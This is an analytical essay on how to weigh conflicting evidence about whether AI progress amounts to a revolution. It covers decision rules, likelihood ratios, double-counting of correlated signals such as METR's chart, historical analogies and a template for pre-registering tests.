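If no single event will persuade everyone, an analyst has to reach a verdict from conflicting test results. The analyst could require every test to pass, require a set number to pass, or use each result to raise or lower the estimated probability of a revolution. The analyst should choose the rule before the results come in.

### Passing every test, or enough of them

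Suppose there are five tests, and each detects a real revolution 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 20% of the time. The table shows how the first two rules would perform.

| Rule | Real revolutions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All five must pass, and the tests are independent | 33% | 0.03% |
| Three of five must pass, and the tests are independent | 94% | 6% |
| Either rule, if one cause drives all five results | 80% | 20% |

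Requiring every test to pass nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses two revolutions out of three. It also delays the verdict until the slowest test passes. An economist who used this rule in 1800 would have concluded that Britain was not having an industrial revolution, because output per person was growing more slowly than before.

Forecasts can have the same weakness. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplied the probabilities of a chain of events it treated as necessary and got 0.4%. Ten events, each 58% likely, are enough to produce a figure that low. If some of the events are unnecessary, the figure is too low. The paper suggests that readers who consider an event unnecessary set its probability to 100%.

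Requiring three passes out of five works much better when the tests are independent. But this rule gives a narrow pass the same weight as an overwhelming one, and it is easy to manipulate. Someone can turn one pass into three by counting programming scores, mathematics scores and time horizons separately.

Epoch AI's study of four capability measures shows how the rules can disagree. Progress had sped up on three of the measures but not on the fourth. If the question is whether AI is improving faster at every kind of task, a rule requiring all four to show a speed-up gives "no" and a three-out-of-four rule gives "yes". Neither answer is reliable, because the three measures that showed a speed-up overlap heavily and the result for the fourth rests on little early data.

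Economists use a more flexible rule to date American recessions. *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* explains how a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research looks for a fall in economic activity that is deep, widespread and lasting. Each condition must hold to some degree, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weak result on another. The 2020 recession lasted only two months, but the committee counted it because the fall was so large and widespread. The committee has no fixed weights for its indicators. It also rejects the popular definition of a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, which would count very small declines and would have missed the 2001 recession.

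This approach suits recessions because the committee can compare a new one with dozens of earlier ones. Anyone judging AI has far fewer cases to compare, and a rule without fixed weights makes it easy to reach the verdict they already wanted.

### Turning signals into a probability

The third rule starts with the odds of a revolution. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance of a revolution for every four of no revolution, or a probability of 20%. The rule then multiplies the odds by each signal's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the signal is if there is a revolution than if there isn't.

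Take three signals that are each three times likelier under a revolution. If they are independent, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{4}\times3\times3\times3=\frac{27}{4}$$

or 6.75 to 1, which is a probability of 87%. "Independent" here means that once we know whether there is a revolution, seeing one signal doesn't help us predict the others. If all three signals come from one cause, they count only once. The odds are then 3 to 4, and the probability is about 43%. The same three headlines can therefore support a fairly confident "yes" or a "probably not".

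Most real cases fall in between. The analyst should ask how much likelier each new signal is under a revolution, given the signals already counted. Suppose a report of faster progress has raised the odds of a revolution to 3 to 4, and forecasters who read it then shorten their timelines. If they would do this 90% of the time when there is a revolution and 80% when there isn't, their revisions multiply the odds by only 1.125, which raises the probability of a revolution from 43% to 46%.

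Missing signals also count as evidence. If a signal appears in 60% of revolutions and 20% of other periods, its absence halves the odds of a revolution (40/80). But suppose economic growth speeds up early in only 10% of revolutions, compared with 5% of other periods. Its absence then barely changes the odds (90/95). Weak growth figures can therefore count against a revolution without overriding the other signals.

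The main danger of this rule is false precision, because its inputs are usually guesses. If each of the three independent signals is only twice as likely under a revolution as under a steady trend, rather than three times, the probability of a revolution falls from 87% to 67%. If the ratios stay at 3 but the starting probability is 5%, the result is 59%. An analyst should report the range of results from several reasonable sets of inputs.

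Multiplying many signals makes the problem worse. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019) multiplied seven pieces of evidence together for each of nine categories. In one category, the probability went from 85% after the first piece to 99.9997% after the sixth. The overall result was lower, at 83%, but only because it was an average that included categories the evidence had barely affected. Six pieces of evidence can justify near-certainty only if they don't overlap, and evidence about AI overlaps a great deal.

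### Tracing signals to their source

Much of the excitement of 2026 comes from METR's time-horizon chart. According to The Indian Express, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart obsessively, AI companies compete for the highest score, and the hope of keeping the curve rising is one reason for the spending on data centers. The chart also shapes forecasts. The AI Futures Project, whose office is one floor above METR's, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

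METR's November report on Anthropic prompted many of that month's shorter timelines, and Zvi also lists new predictions from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member. Mother Jones points out that the people who study extreme risks from AI are still a small circle. Most of what the report, the new forecasts and the alarmed news coverage had in common came from one set of measurements at one company, so a reader who saw all three in the same month could mistake them for three separate signals.

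If those measurements are wrong, many other signals will be wrong too. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's chart relies on unrealistic tasks and on human times from a small, biased sample of METR's peers, and that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. Internal OpenAI data give this criticism some support. Naam found that the length of task the company's agents complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. Even if the chart were flawless, many experts repeating it would add little evidence beyond the chart itself.

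Forecasts and progress also influence each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, notes that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and make regulation seem urgent. The money buys computing power, which improves the models and makes the next forecast more optimistic. Gordon Moore described something similar in the chip industry, where Moore's Law became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies feared falling behind the pace it predicted. A forecast that comes true this way was accurate, but the forecast, the investment and the better models are not three independent signals.

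The RAND study also says that shorter timelines are more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models have all moved in the same direction. It calls these methods independent, but warns elsewhere that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make them err in the same direction. The warning matters more, because survey respondents and prediction-market traders had all seen ChatGPT and may have changed their forecasts for the same reason.

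To avoid double counting, an analyst can write down the original observation behind each signal and group the signals that share one. The forecasts that followed METR's report belong in the same group as the report. The mathematical proofs of 2026 belong in another, because a computer can check them without relying on anything METR published. Surveys of working hours form a third group. Even these groups overlap a little, since the models that produced the proofs also raised the benchmark scores.

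### Five episodes

The grid shows how earlier episodes and the present score on the five kinds of test. Each score is based on what a careful observer could have known by the date in the first column.

| Episode | Capability trend | Surprise | Use | Economic effect | Social response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems, 1985 | No: success on narrow problems | Unknown: no scored forecasts | Partly: some large companies | No | Yes: programs in three countries |
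| Deep learning, 2013 | Partly: a jump of 3 to 6 years | Unknown: no scored forecasts | Partly: quick inside one specialty | No | No |
| ChatGPT, mid-2024 | Partly: GPT-4, then a flat year | Yes: researchers cut decades from timelines | Yes: 39% of American adults by August | No | Yes: laws, letters and summits |
| Reasoning models, late 2025 | Yes: a faster trend | Partly: depends on the forecasters | Partly: wide but shallow | No | Partly: more spending, few binding rules |
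| Late 2026 | Partly: faster at Anthropic, steady in public | Yes: Millennium problems | Partly: 6.3% of working hours | Unclear: mostly spending on AI | Partly: much talk, one binding order |

Under the strict rule, none of the five episodes is a revolution. If three clear passes are enough, only ChatGPT qualifies, although its release changed access to language models more than their capabilities. If partial passes count, the reasoning models and late 2026 qualify too. The verdict on the present therefore depends on whether partial passes count, which is a good reason to decide that in advance.

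The earliest signals that proved correct were adoption by specialists and results that exceeded forecasts. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, a mathematics score came in far above forecasts. In image recognition, specialists' quick switch to deep learning after 2012 was a better sign of what was coming than AlexNet's score.

The capability trend correctly signaled a break in 2024, but the break became obvious only after several more models. Lee gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1. At the old rate, the horizon would have doubled three times in the 21 months between GPT-4 and the full version of o1, and it doubled 3.3 times. That put o1 only two or three months ahead of the old trend, so an observer at the end of 2024 could easily have missed the break.

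Social response gave the clearest false alarm, in the 1980s, and it missed deep learning in 2012. It can also fade while progress continues. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a 2025 update to an international report on AI safety, that reasoning models had become "unremarkable tools used by millions daily". Over roughly the same period, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%.

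Economic data came late or not at all. The RAND study cites research from Denmark that found minimal effects on the labor market through early 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Economic data would not have produced the false alarm of the 1980s, but only because they gave no clear signal in any of the first four episodes.

Five cases are too few to validate a rule, and at most four can count because nobody knows yet how the last one will turn out. A rule that got all four right could still have an error rate as high as 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With five tests, there are 31 rules that require every test in a particular set to pass. If each rule were no better than a coin toss, about two of them would still get all four cases right. The cases are also famous, only one is a clear failure, and the later ones built on the earlier ones. The grid can suggest which tests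 tend to be early or late, but it can't establish how often they are wrong.

### The cost of being early or late

People who agree on the probability of a revolution can reasonably disagree about whether to act on it. Let $F$ be the cost of acting when there is no revolution, and $M$ the cost of failing to act when there is one. If the probability is $p$, acting has the lower expected cost when

$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

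A regulator who thinks missing a revolution would be nine times as bad as a false alarm should act whenever the probability of a revolution is above 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false alarm is 19 times as bad as missing a revolution, the threshold is 95%.

If a regulator acts late, companies could deploy dangerous models without safeguards. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares officials who ignore early dates for transformative AI to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. But acting early also has drawbacks. The RAND study points out that premature rules can favor large companies that can afford to comply, and can discourage research whose value no one will ever be able to measure. It also warns that the threat of catastrophe can justify almost any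 amount of precaution.

A regulator therefore needs a different threshold for each action. Requiring outside tests of a model costs much less than banning its training, so it makes sense at a lower probability. Different actions should also rely on different evidence. In the RAND study's framework, security measures respond to what models have demonstrably done, while help for workers can respond to job losses and falling wages. But governments need years to set up retraining programs and better unemployment insurance, so they have to start some of that work before people lose their jobs.

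Economists faced a similar problem when they wanted governments to respond to recessions early without reacting to every bad month. In *Sequential Signals of Recession and Recovery*, Zarnowitz and Moore proposed a system in which later signals confirm early ones. They found that it would have identified every American recession and recovery since 1949 without long delays or false alarms, although such systems usually perform better on past data than on new data. For AI, a large surprise or a jump in capability could prompt cheap, reversible steps, and deeper use or a lasting change in the trend could justify expensive ones.

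An investor's threshold depends on the price. If share prices imply a 60% chance of a revolution and the investor thinks the chance is 50%, the shares are too expensive. If prices imply 10%, the same belief is a reason to buy. Timing matters too, because people who bought internet shares in early 2000 were right about the technology and still lost most of their money.

Historians can wait, because a late verdict does little harm and a wrong one may stay in textbooks for decades. The NBER's recession committee also waits. The Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel says its priority is "not to be the fastest, but to be definitive". Going by the NBER's dates for the last six cycles, the committee took an average of seven months to announce that a recession had begun and 15 months to announce that one had ended. It has not changed a date since 1978.

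If the probability of an AI revolution were 43%, the regulator in this example would act, the historian would wait, and the investor would check the price, though all three could accept the same evidence. People who argue about whether to say "revolution" sometimes disagree about which mistake would be worse.

### Dating an era from the inside

Historians rarely date an era by a single event. Common choices for the end of the Middle Ages include the fall of Constantinople in 1453, the Gutenberg Bible of about 1455, Columbus's first voyage in 1492 and Martin Luther's 95 theses in 1517. The average of these dates is about 1480, when nothing as famous happened, but together the events show that politics, technology, exploration and religion all changed within about 65 years.

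Agreement across different fields is good evidence that a change was broad, even if the fields did not all change at the same time. Even in recessions, income, sales, employment and production turn at different times, and Hall, in *The business cycle dating process*, calls this the basic difficulty in dating them. The committee that dates US recessions put the end of one at June 2009, eight months before employment stopped falling.

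The method works much less well while an era is still under way. Nobody in 1455 could have known that historians would pair the Gutenberg Bible with Columbus's voyage in 1492. For AI, someone might choose AlexNet in 2012, ChatGPT in 2022, the first reasoning models in 2024 and the Navier–Stokes solution in 2026. Their average date is 2021, but adding one important event in 2035 would move it to 2024. All four are also events in AI itself, and to match the historians' method, the list would need turning points in politics, work or culture. It's too early to tell which recent events in those fields will matter.

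Geologists recently tried to decide whether a new epoch had begun in their own time. In 2009 a working group began to consider whether human activity had started an epoch called the Anthropocene. After years of debate it proposed a start around 1950, when nuclear tests were spreading radioactive fallout around the world, and chose a lake in Ontario whose sediments record the change. Zhong (2024) reports in *Are We in the ‘Anthropocene,’ the Human Age?* that a committee rejected the proposal in early 2024 by 12 votes to four, with two abstentions. Perry (2024) reports that the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the vote.

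The committee's members didn't deny that people have transformed the planet, but several objected that 1950 was far too late a start date, because farming, colonization and the industrial revolution had already changed it. As The Conversation explains, scientists can instead call the Anthropocene an "event", a looser term that needs no official start date. One committee member, Jan Piotrowski, told Zhong that it would be up to later generations to decide how to rank it.

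An observer can describe a large change in AI while it is under way without naming the year it began or knowing how it will eventually rank against other changes. In Forethought's essay, Ord compares this to hikers climbing into a cloud. They can't say exactly when they entered it, but they were right to rope themselves together beforehand. Vague terms such as "transformative AI" are useful for planning while the change is still far off, but much less useful once people are arguing about whether it has already happened.

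### A template to fill in beforehand

Most of the errors described here are easier to avoid if the analyst chooses a test, and decides how to measure the result, before seeing it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked AI researchers which milestones would change their minds, and one suggested AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic's employees have since reported a twelvefold gain, but in informal polls that METR considers very weak evidence. Whether AI has reached the milestone depends on how productivity is measured, which nobody specified.

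It also helps to record what a result would mean before it arrives, so that nobody can quietly change its importance afterward. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to imagine that AI had matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast.

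The example below tests for a second trend break, using the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI's public index has followed since September 2024.

| Item | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One claim about a rate, a field or society | Public AI models are improving faster than they did from 2024 to 2026 |
| Measure | The data source and the rule for including models | Record scores on the ECI, public models only, dated by release |
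| Baseline | The earlier period and its rate | September 2024 to June 2026, 14 points a year |
| Threshold | The smallest change that would count | At least 21 points a year, across at least five new records |
| Date of review | A fixed date, whatever the news | December 5, 2027 |
| What would count against it | A result that would lower confidence in the claim | A rate below 17.5 points a year |

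At a rate of 21 points a year, the record would be about 7 points above the old line after one year, outside the margin of roughly 5 points that Epoch AI allows for a single model. If the rate is between 17.5 and 21, or there are fewer than five new records, the result is inconclusive, and the analyst should set a new review date and keep the same threshold.
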